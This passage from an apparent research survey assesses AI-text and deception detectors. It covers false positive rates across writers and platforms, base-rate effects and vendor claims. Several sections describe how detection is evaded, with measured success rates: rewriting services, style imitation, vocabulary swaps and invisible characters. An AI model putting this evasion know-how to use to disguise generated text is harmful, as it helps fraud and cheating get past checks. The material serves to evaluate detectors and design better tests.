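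Attackers can also adapt to checks. If a company always calls back on the number in its supplier records, those records become a target. Ho and colleagues therefore want a defence to be tested against new attacks after its designers have finished it. Adapting to a check may still be harder than adapting to a detector. A fraudster can try many wordings of one email, but to pass a callback they must also control the phone line, alter the records or win over an employee. Researchers can measure the effect of adaptation in a trial by giving attackers time to study the defence and comparing the attack prevention rate before and after.

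### Where there is no decision point

The framework suits payments because someone either sends the money or doesn't, and investigators can usually establish later whether the request was real. It also suits the disaster posts described earlier, where a rescue service decides whether to send a boat, and both a wasted trip and an ignored plea for help count as failures.

Decisions are harder to measure when the target is public opinion. A voter may see hundreds of true and false claims over several months, and no single claim leads to a decision that an evaluator could observe. The ballot is secret, and there is no correct vote to compare it with. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes a cycle in which social conditions make people receptive to false narratives, actors produce content, platforms and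 users amplify it, and the consequences change the conditions for the next campaign. The survey objects that detectors focus on the content and often act too late. It shares this complaint with Ho and colleagues but doesn't adopt their measure of success, since much of its answer is earlier detection, for instance of accounts that act together.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes measuring a whole community instead. It defines epistemic security as the capacity to sustain a shared view of reality and accountable decisions under adversarial pressure, and suggests five measures. The examples below use a hypothetical false report that a polling station has closed.

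| Measure | What an evaluator would record |
|---|---|
| Authenticity coverage | The share of widely seen election media with verifiable provenance |
| Correction latency | How long people take to agree that the report is fake, and how many of those it reached also see the correction |
| Manipulation susceptibility | How much a similar report changes beliefs or behaviour in a controlled experiment |
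| Verification load | The staff time spent on checking, and the burden on people who make genuine announcements |
| Attribution stability | How reliably investigators can trace such reports as their makers change tactics |

Manipulation susceptibility comes closest to measuring decisions, because it can include people's actions and compare them with those of a group that saw nothing false. Authenticity coverage still measures content, and it would rise if every campaign signed its misleading videos. Correction latency is useful only when there is a deadline, and then it works much like the decision margin. If the polls close at eight, for example, a correction at six can still protect some votes. A lie that slowly changes someone's view of a candidate has no such deadline, so correction latency is not a useful measure for it.

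Ferrara also warns that a society can fail by believing nothing, even true evidence, as well as by believing too easily. A campaign that taught people to distrust every video could make them less likely to fall for fakes but also help a politician dismiss a genuine recording. An experiment on public opinion therefore needs true reports as well as false ones, just as a payment trial needs honest invoices.

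The burden of checking may also fall unevenly. Ferrara notes that people without lawyers, specialised tools or verified identities could suffer most when institutions demand more proof. An average verification load could hide this difference, so evaluators would have to measure the load separately for different groups.

Ferrara suggests these measures but gives no values for them. Even with good data, someone would have to decide how much delay to genuine announcements to accept for a faster correction. A company can compare staff time with stolen money, but an election authority has no common unit for comparing delayed announcements with faster corrections.

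## Errors on ordinary text when deception is rare

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from tests of detectors on their own, with no decision at stake. Researchers usually run a detector on text that predates the AI tools people might have used to write it, as Visokay and colleagues did with old web pages, so every flag is an error. These tests have found false positive rates from 0% to 100%, with both extremes coming from a single study.

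### Writers working in a second language

In the best-known study, from 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that restates the study, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on the American ones. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually predictable wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them.

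This fits how the older statistical tests work. Someone with a smaller English vocabulary tends to choose more predictable words, which lowers the text's surprisal. But the result applies to detectors from 2023, and later tests don't show a consistent bias.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was available. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English exam. But both detectors made so few errors that a small difference would have been hard to see, and applicants to an English-language master's programme probably write English better than many TOEFL candidates.

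*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) examined the same question for Czech, using three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and its results differed considerably from those of Liang and colleagues. Non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictable essays, on average, than native speakers, so a test that penalises predictable wording would not single out the non-native speakers.

Many detectors that anyone can download still do badly on academic English. Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) ran 13 of them on manuscripts non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Four simple tests based on word probabilities each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI-generated, while the detector Binoculars flagged almost none. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so academic style alone may explain the high rates.

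Park and colleagues could, however, compare each manuscript with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The author and the content stayed the same, and only the English improved. After editing, the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. An author who pays for editing in the hope of avoiding a false accusation could therefore make one more likely, depending on the detector. (One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which sells editing.)

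Autistic writers have also complained of false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. With every post cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the choice of forum is only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic. The detector is also very old, so the result is weak evidence about the products schools and publishers use now.

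### Comments on social media

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested open research detectors on political comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have generated such comments with AI. They left out comments of 50 tokens or fewer (roughly 40 words) because the detectors did worse on those. The table shows the share of comments wrongly flagged as AI-generated in three Reddit communities, with margins of error of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

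| Detector | r/Democrat | r/Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers had set up RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to wrongly flag only 1% of the human texts in their test data. On real comments, including those under YouTube news videos, the two detectors flagged between 9% and 21%. A platform that relied on the 1% figure would have had 9 to 21 times as many false alarms as it expected.

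Dutta and colleagues' data clearly show that detectors' errors differ between communities, but this is weaker than their conclusion that the detectors disfavour liberal political discourse. RADAR and RAIDAR flagged the Democratic forum much more often than the Republican one, but Binoculars showed almost no difference and Ghostbuster flagged the Republican forum more often. On YouTube, the detectors flagged comments on videos from the liberal channel MSNBC slightly more often than comments on Fox News videos, but flagged comments on CNN videos about as often as those on Fox News or less often. A platform therefore couldn't tell which side its detector would disadvantage without testing that detector.

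The pattern is more consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people, which Ghostbuster, RAIDAR and RADAR all tended to wrongly flag more often than news comments in general. Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 27–30% of these comments, compared with 17–21% of news comments in general. A platform that removed flagged comments would have wrongly removed a larger share of comments about LGBTQ+ people than of most others.

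Dutta and colleagues also retrained RAIDAR on its own false positives, a method similar to the one Emi and Spero used for Pangram. The false positive rate on Fox News comments fell from 14.8% to 9.3%, and the improvements for the other two channels were smaller. The audit didn't include any leading commercial detectors, so it doesn't show how Pangram or GPTZero would perform on the same comments.

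### Essays, abstracts and articles

Commercial detectors have made far fewer errors on longer prose. The admissions essays were about 250–500 words long, and each applicant submitted at least five. The ranges below cover the 2020–2022 application years. The 2022 deadline was one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Isley and colleagues assume that no applicant had used it.

| Verdicts counted as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
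|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

An admissions office judges applicants, so the last column matters more to it than the one before. If a detector wrongly flags 2.8% of essays and its errors are independent, about 13% of people who submit five essays will have at least one flagged. The actual figure was 11.9%, which suggests that the errors were spread over many applicants rather than concentrated on a few with an unusual style. The risk accumulates in the same way for a student who hands in forty essays over a degree.

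Other tests of commercial detectors have found no errors on human text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of papers published in 2013–2015, and neither flagged any. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had the same result with 200 human texts from before 2022, divided equally between abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, reports a test on 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of those written entirely by people.

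These samples are small. Finding no errors in 306 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, and finding none in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on a much larger sample of 20,100 old web pages, and it flagged two, a rate of about 0.01%.

Results on newer text are harder to interpret. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues don't treat these figures as false positive rates, because the abstracts' writers may have used AI. The rise from zero suggests that many did. But Pangram flagged only 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Theologians may use AI more, or Pangram may make more mistakes on their recent writing, and nobody can separate the two explanations without knowing how the abstracts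 were written.

Some people who use AI only to edit their prose could also be falsely accused of having it write their work. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of the older abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results. A university that allows help with wording would be wrong to treat such a flag as proof that a student had AI write the whole piece.

### Why the results differ so much

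The choice of detector explains a great deal, but no detector has a single false positive rate. Two open detectors change places when the text changes:

| Detector | Reddit | Academic manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 1.7% | 93.1% |
| Binoculars | 14.6–21.4% | 0.0% |

The Reddit figures come from different samples, since Chambers and Kelley used posts of at least 1,000 characters and Dutta and colleagues included much shorter comments. The studies may also have used different settings. Even so, a university that chose OpenAI's detector because it did well on Reddit would accuse nearly everyone.

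Length probably accounts for part of the difference. In the study by Chambers and Kelley, shorter posts were falsely flagged more often, even though all were above OpenAI's recommended minimum length. Jabarian and Imas found the same with Pangram on very short reviews. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram works best on complete sentences and on texts of more than 100 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that and lack complete sentences, so the good results on essays may not apply to them.

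A badly chosen threshold can make a detector look much worse than it is. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested one open classifier on scientific abstracts. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 76.3% of the human-written abstracts as AI-generated. At 0.9999, it flagged none of them but caught only 1.2% of AI text.

Creanga and Dinu say they found no single threshold that worked well. But they also report an AUROC of 1.000 for this classifier on abstracts, which means that nearly every AI abstract scored higher than nearly every human one. Some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9999 should have separated most of them, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The 76% is better evidence against using default settings on formal writing than against detection in general.

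The error rate also depends heavily on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. Counting them as AI raised Pangram's error rate on the admissions essays from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. In Epoch AI's tests, it also reduced the share of AI-written style imitations that Pangram missed, from 10.1% to 6.1%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* counts "mixed" as AI, which may suit an estimate for a whole election but would be risky in a disciplinary hearing.

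Headers, essay questions and formatting codes left in a file can change a detector's verdict. When Isley and colleagues removed them before the final test, the verdict changed on 1,015 essays across all six years of applications, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads a whole document, including the assignment instructions, may therefore get a different result from one who pastes in only the student's words.

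### Vendors' claims

Karr and colleagues note that Pangram and GPTZero both advertise false positive rates below 1%. The independent results on older prose are consistent with those claims if users count only "AI" verdicts. At the 0.004% rate that the company claims for Pangram 4, the detector would flag about one of the old web pages on average. It flagged two, which is well within the range of chance.

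Other companies' claims have held up much less well. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, which sells an AI content detector, of misleading its customers. Workado had advertised the detector as 98% accurate and said it was developed using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been prepared only for academic content. According to the National Law Review, the detector was 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose content, a rate the FTC compared to a coin toss.

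Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how common each one is. If half the texts in that test were AI-written, an accuracy of 53% means the detector's true positive rate was only 6 percentage points above its false positive rate. It might have caught 56% of AI texts while flagging 50% of human ones, or caught 6% while flagging no human ones. Even a true accuracy of 98% could mean that the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human texts and missed no AI texts.

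The FTC approved its final order in August 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, notify affected customers and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The order doesn't require Workado's detector to reach any particular accuracy, so a buyer still has to ask what kind of text the evidence covers.

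### A platform with 100 million posts a day

Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare the target is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect outside AI text, with a program that used sudden price moves to identify major economic announcements. The researchers ran the same program on different lists of dates and checked its detections against official records. When every date on the list had a real announcement, none of the detections were false. When 82% of the dates had one, 9% of the detections were false, and when only about 10% had one, 82% of the detections were false.

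On a large platform, deceptive posts may be much rarer than that. Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day and 0.1% of them are deceptive, which makes 100,000 deceptive posts and 99.9 million innocent ones. A detector that catches 90% of the deceptive posts flags 90,000 of them and misses 10,000. Its precision varies widely with the false positive rate. The last column assumes that each flag takes two minutes to check and that reviewers work eight hours a day.

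| False positive rate | Innocent posts flagged each day | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,985,000 | 0.6% | about 62,800 |
| 2% | 1,998,000 | 4.3% | about 8,700 |
| 0.5% | 499,500 | 15.3% | about 2,460 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 90.0% | about 420 |

The error rate in the top row is close to Binoculars' rate on two of the Reddit forums, and the second row is close to Pangram's rate on very short reviews. The bottom row matches Pangram 4's rate on old web pages. All of those tests measured errors on human writing. On a real platform, an authorship detector would also flag honest posts that people wrote with AI, so an even smaller share of the flagged posts would be deceptive.

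At a false positive rate of 0.5%, automatic removal would be hard to defend, because the platform would delete more than five innocent posts for every deceptive one. The flags could still help human reviewers, who would read fewer than 600,000 posts instead of 100 million. Deceptive posts would be about 150 times as common among the flagged posts as on the whole platform. But about 17 of every 20 flagged posts would be innocent, and a tired reviewer might start dismissing flags without reading the posts carefully.

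At 0.01%, nine flags in ten would be right, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of approving them all. The platform would then remove almost 10,000 innocent posts a day, or about 3.6 million a year. The users who wrote them might also find it harder to win an appeal than with a worse detector, because the platform would have good reason to trust its flags.

A person's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with every post. If errors were independent, someone who posted once a day for a year would have an 84% chance of at least one false flag at the 0.5% rate, and a 3.6% chance at the 0.01% rate. But errors would probably fall more often on people whose subjects or style the detector handles badly, such as those discussing LGBTQ+ issues in the audit by Dutta and colleagues.

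These results also depend on the assumed base rate. If only 0.01% of posts were deceptive, then even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, only 47% of the posts a detector flagged would be deceptive.

A false accusation can harm someone before any formal decision is made. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes the flags cost her the job, though the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. She now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human.

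The client's use of several detectors may have made the evidence seem stronger than it was. Detectors that react to the same features of a text will often make the same mistakes, so a second flag isn't independent evidence. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, suggested to NPR that editors could limit the harm by rejecting a suspect submission without accusing its author. An editor can decline a story without claiming to know who wrote it, but a university can't fail a student for cheating without making that claim.

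### Tests that would settle the question

Optimists and critics could settle much of their disagreement about false alarms by testing detectors on text known to be human-written, taken from the setting where an institution plans to use them. A university could use essays that students submitted for the same courses before ChatGPT, and a platform could use its own old posts. Before the test, the testers would have to fix the threshold and decide how to count "mixed" verdicts. They should also measure how much AI text the detector catches at that threshold.

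Lower false positive rates take larger tests to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, testers need about 600 human texts with no false flags, and to show that it is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000. Even Pangram 4's result on old web pages is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.036%, which would lower precision in the platform example from 90% to about 70%. A platform would also need enough posts from each large community to detect differences like those Dutta and colleagues found.

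Detector makers train on large amounts of old text, which may include some of the public posts later used to test their detectors. This is less likely with private archives, such as the admissions essays. Old text may also differ from how people write now, partly because some may have picked up phrases from AI text. Testers could therefore add new text written under supervision, for instance in an exam room, although exam answers differ from essays written at home.

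The results wouldn't stay valid for long. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that detectors' effectiveness changes as companies update their tools and AI models, often in less than a semester. An institution would have to repeat the test after each major update, or at least keep a set of human texts ready for repeating it.

Testers of a deception detector need posts that someone has checked and found to be honest. A post that predates language models isn't necessarily honest, because people were deceiving each other online long before then.

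## Errors when the author tries to avoid detection

The writers in those tests of false alarms had nothing to hide. Fraudsters and cheating students do, and they try to make a detector miss. They have four main ways of doing it:

- Rewriting: another model or a commercial service rewords the AI text.
- Imitation: the model copies a particular person's style.
- Vocabulary changes: synonyms, or plainer or fancier words, replace the model's usual choices.
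- Character changes: the text looks the same to a reader but different to software, for instance because it contains invisible characters.

*RAID* (2024), a benchmark of more than six million texts, found that deliberate changes to AI text substantially lowered detectors' performance. Detectors also performed poorly on text from unfamiliar models and on unfamiliar subjects. Chris Callison-Burch, one of the benchmark's authors, was struck by how many start-ups claimed up to 99% accuracy on such a hard problem, according to Tech Brew's *Most AI text detectors still aren't as reliable as advertised, study finds* (2024).

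Results from 2026 are just as hard to reconcile. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on several collections of disguised text, in which Pangram 4 caught 100% of one collection and 9% of another.

### Imitating an author

Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author. One imitated the author's style, based on samples of their work, and the other covered the same topic in response to a plain request of a few words. There were 297 AI passages of each kind.

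| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations missed: blogs | Fiction | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

All three detectors were nearly perfect on plain AI text, but they missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientists. One likely reason is that scientific prose is so conventional that it contains fewer signs of AI authorship. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations, but only 5% of Claude's and 5% of GPT-5.5's. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 science passages, though with so few passages the true rate could be from about 32% to 65%.

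Someone posing as a chief executive has a reason to imitate that person's style even when there is no detector to evade. But the authors in Epoch AI's test are well known and have published a great deal, while a fraudster may have little of an executive's writing to copy. The models also got no feedback from the detectors, so someone who could check each draft against a detector would probably evade detection more often.

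### Changing the vocabulary

The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a larger test presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The researchers took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT's release and had language models write a counterpart to each one. They ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors.

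Across the five detectors, false positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. The lowest false positive rate and the highest false negative rate could belong to the same detector, because one that flags almost nothing would have both. Two of the detectors did well at first, but reliability fell dramatically when the researchers had the AI papers generated again with more complex vocabulary.

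Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, concludes that nobody should use these tools to judge individual papers or to estimate how much academic writing is AI-generated. The objection to judging individual papers is stronger, because a researcher can correct an overall estimate for a detector's known error rates. But evasion makes it hard to know what share of AI papers a detector catches. If a researcher assumes 90% and the real figure is 45%, the corrected estimate will be about half the true share, even with no false positives.

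### Rewriting

The worst result comes from Karr and colleagues, who ran their AI-edited and AI-written abstracts through a commercial rewriting service. Before the rewriting, Pangram 3.2 missed 19% of the abstracts based on papers from 2013–2015, and GPTZero missed 44%. Afterward, Pangram missed 98.5% and GPTZero 96.0%.

Pangram's high miss rate is a bigger problem because the detector also flagged 64% of the abstracts that a model had only polished. An honest author who used AI to improve their wording was about 40 times as likely to be flagged as one who sent AI text through the service.

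The rewritten abstracts contained fewer long words and less academic vocabulary. But in the Florida test, more complex vocabulary fooled the detectors, so plain wording can't be the general reason text passes as human. It's more likely that classifiers learn the usual style of AI models, and text can differ from that style by being either plainer or more complex.

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this for 11 commercial rewriting services on essays, news articles, business emails and other texts from a public leaderboard. Depending on the service, 35–65% of the texts that contained numbers, names or quoted phrases had at least one changed or dropped. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, and without them the range was 11–58%.

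A wrong account number in a payment email would make the fraud fail, but the fraudster can correct it by hand in a few seconds. A fake restaurant review may contain no facts worth checking. The services that evaded detectors best were also not clearly less accurate, because the correlation between evasion and accuracy was too uncertain to rule out no relationship.

Newer detectors are better at catching AI text after some kinds of rewriting. The table shows the share of AI text that Pangram 4 and the open detector EditLens each caught in tests by Rajendhran and colleagues.

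| Altered text | Pangram 4, before | Pangram 4, after | EditLens, before | EditLens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes and synonyms, mixed long texts | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 53.1% |
| Eleven kinds of alteration, mixed texts | 99.7% | 97.9% | 92.9% | 84.1% |
| Rewriting services, mixed texts | 100% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 71.0% |
| One rewriting service, student essays | 99.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 4.9% |
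| One rewriting service, peer reviews | 98.1% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 0% |
| The service and abstracts from Karr and colleagues | 96.4% | 9.0% | 69.4% | 0.4% |

Rajendhran and colleagues report that altering the text lowered Pangram 4's detection rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points across seven collections. That average excludes the abstracts in the bottom row because their ideas came from people. Including them would raise the average drop to about 15 points. Jenna Russell, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote Pangram's technical report, and Pangram gave the project research credits, but the study also reports the unfavourable result.

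In Schnell's example, a detector caught 95 of the 100 AI-written essays among 10,000. If all 100 cheats used a service that cut the detection rate to 9%, the detector would correctly flag 9 essays and still wrongly flag 495. Precision would fall from 16% to 1.8%. An unflagged essay would have a 0.96% chance of being AI-written, almost the same as the 1% chance before anyone ran the detector.

### Changing characters, and testing human text too

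Most evasion tests alter only the AI text and compare it with untouched human writing. Shill and Nandi (2026) argue in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that this is misleading, because grammar tools, formatting and copying also change honest text. They made the same alterations to human and AI text and ran nine open detectors on both.

The difference was largest for invisible characters. The table shows what these did to a simple test based on word probabilities.

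| Texts compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Untouched AI text and untouched human text | 0.752 |
| Altered AI text and untouched human text | 0.996 |
| Altered AI text and altered human text | 0.576 |

The altered AI text appears much easier to detect in the middle row because the test was reacting to the alteration itself. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, it flagged 98% of altered human documents.

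Shill and Nandi tried 162 combinations of detector and alteration across two collections. In 39 of them, altering the AI text seemed to improve detection, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. None of the gains remained when the human text was altered too. With its recommended larger models, Fast-DetectGPT did better on unaltered text but flagged 99.9% of human documents containing invisible characters, while a version with a smaller model flagged 2%.

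Software can easily undo this kind of change. Removing the invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought the simple test's false positive rate back to 1%. Replacing look-alike letters and collapsing extra spaces also restored most of the lost detection. A detector that fails on invisible characters may only lack a step that removes them. In one of the collections that Rajendhran and colleagues used, Pangram 4 caught every AI text with invisible characters, while EditLens caught none.

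Synonyms are a harder problem, because the software can't identify which words the author replaced. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words, Binoculars detected 30% of AI texts instead of 74%, with the threshold still set for 1% false positives on unaltered human text. The detection rates of the two trained classifiers fell much less, but they had detected fewer than a quarter of the AI texts before the substitutions.

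Paraphrasing with an older model raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered the share of AI texts it caught at the strict threshold from 74% to 68%. The paraphrased texts had more uniform scores, so more of them ranked above a typical human text but fewer scored high enough to be flagged. A school that compared detectors by AUROC would have seen an improvement even though the detector was catching fewer AI texts.

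### Detecting ideas instead of words

Most of these evasions leave the content largely alone. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore built IdeaLens, a detector that tries to recognise AI-generated ideas. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reduces the document to an outline of its claims, events and advice.
2. For training, another model paraphrases the outline to remove the author's wording.
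3. A classifier learns to tell outlines of human documents from outlines of AI documents.

Across the same seven collections, IdeaLens detected an average of 89.6% of AI documents before alteration and 83.2% afterwards. Character changes made almost no difference, since the outline doesn't preserve them. But one rewriting service cut IdeaLens's detection rate on student essays from 90% to 58%, apparently because the service also changed the content. Only 43% of the points in the original outlines remained after rewriting.

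IdeaLens is even less suited to catching fraud than its detection rate suggests, because it classifies the ideas in a text rather than the wording. A fraudster who invents a scam and asks a model to write the email has supplied the ideas, so IdeaLens would be correct to classify them as human. Detecting AI-generated ideas in text that people wrote is useful mainly to schools and publishers. When people wrote 50 stories from scratch using AI-generated outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 8%.

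### Audio, images and video

Detectors for other media also do much worse outside their usual tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark of audio, images and video that circulated online in 2024, found that the AUROC of leading open detectors was 45–50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. The people who made the fakes may not have had any detector in mind, so the drop doesn't measure deliberate evasion, but it shows how much a deceiver can gain just by using a newer generator. LinkedIn's detector for profile photographs had the same weakness with faces from Midjourney.

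### Why the studies disagree

Tests of what seems to be the same evasion method can give opposite results. The company whose service Karr and colleagues studied also has a service on the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used. There, seven commercial detectors estimated, on average, only a 0.13 probability that the service's output was human-written, so they mostly recognised it. The two tests used different settings, texts and detectors, and the company or the detector makers may have released an update in between. The averages for the other services ranged from 0.18 to 0.96, so a study that tries only one service could find that rewriting hardly works or that it nearly always does.

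The effect of even a simple character change on detection can vary widely between collections of text. Rajendhran and colleagues used two collections that include AI text with invisible characters. The detector EditLens caught 0% of this text in one collection and 91% in the other.

Length explains some of the differences between studies. Pangram 4 caught 99.9% of student essays rewritten by one service if they had at least 500 words, but 84.9% of shorter ones. Jabarian and Imas tested the same company's rewriting service in 2025, and Pangram missed at most 5%. But length can't explain the 9% result on abstracts, and the Epoch AI test also suggests that scientific writing is unusually hard for detectors.

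The language of a text can affect detection more than any attempt to disguise it. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model write web pages in 24 languages without trying to evade detection. Pangram 4 caught every page in German, Spanish and Arabic, 69% in Tamil and none in Amharic, so a scammer using AI to write to Amharic speakers would not need to disguise the text to get past it.

Error rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a text. Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a general-purpose model, by asking it who had written each text. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 57% of rewritten government texts, while four specialised detectors caught 5–20%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals. The researchers also set the thresholds for the 5% rate using the same human texts they tested the detectors on, so users couldn't count on the same false positive rate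 with other texts.

Some disagreement may come from the test data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) says it is unresolved whether detectors learn general features of AI writing or quirks of particular text collections. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that line breaks alone can separate human from AI text in several scientific collections. Shill and Nandi found that in one of the prepared test sets of DetectRL, a widely used benchmark, a third of the texts labelled as human were AI-written. A detector that correctly identified those texts as AI-written would have appeared to make false accusations.

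The evader's effort may be the largest difference, and is also the hardest to standardise. Epoch AI's models made one attempt each. At the other extreme, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, ran an automated attack that used full knowledge of their own detector. It changed the verdict on 99.3% of AI texts, but filled them with broken sentences and nonsense that any reader would notice. Real deceivers usually fall between these extremes, because they can often test drafts on the detector but still have to persuade someone with the message.

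### Whether retraining restores detection

Retraining the Pangram detector fixed most of its misses on undisguised AI text, but very few on text rewritten to avoid detection. Pangram 3.2 caught about 81% of the AI versions of older abstracts before rewriting and 1.5% afterwards. The newer Pangram 4 caught 96% before rewriting and 9% afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different sets of abstracts and different rules for turning scores into verdicts.

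Detector makers report more success. *DAMAGE* presents a detector trained to withstand rewriting, and Pangram (2025) says its product is robust to rewriting services, especially the more fluent ones. For version 3.3, Pangram reports a threefold improvement on its own collection of text from models told to evade detection. It doesn't give the starting rate, so detection could have risen from 30% to 90% or from 3% to 9%. The company also saw slightly more false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) claim further gains against evasion and an overall false negative rate of 0.34%, though that rate clearly doesn't apply to the rewritten abstracts.

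A detector's maker can fix it quickly if they have examples of the AI text it misses. Sandhan and colleagues adapted their detector to two new AI models with 25 texts from each, without retraining the underlying classifier, and its performance improved substantially on both. How much it caught still depended on the kind of writing. The version they trained on *RAID* caught 98% of AI text in a collection of academic abstracts but only 4% in a much more informal collection.

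A detector's maker also needs examples of rewritten text to train on. It can buy access to a public rewriting service and use the output, but for a fraudster's private tool it may have to rely on messages that victims report. Each victim might supply only one phishing email, possibly after losing money.

There is less evidence on how long a repair lasts. Rajendhran and colleagues tested four AI models released after the period covered by their training data. ProseLens, their own detector of AI wording, caught 98.8% of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 17.2% of those by Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 caught at least 99.2% of the stories from each model. A detector can therefore remain accurate on several new models, at least for stories, but none of these stories was written to avoid detection. Someone who can test drafts against the repaired detector might undo the repair much sooner.

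### A standing test

To settle how much evasion reduces detection, researchers would need a continuous test that lets evaders respond to each new version of a detector. The leaderboard used by Wang and colleagues comes closest. Every month it publishes the output of commercial rewriting services and the scores several commercial detectors give it. But each round has only 33 source texts, and because all of them are AI-written, the leaderboard can't show whether a detector that catches more rewriting also mislabels more human writing as AI-generated.

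A better test would fix each detector's threshold in advance and include human text with the same ordinary changes that Shill and Nandi studied. Evaders would have stated limits on time, money and attempts, and a rewrite would count as a success only if it kept the facts and served its purpose. A rewritten payment email, for example, would need the right account number and a request that a clerk could believe. The organisers would also need new texts for every round, because detector makers could train on the old ones.

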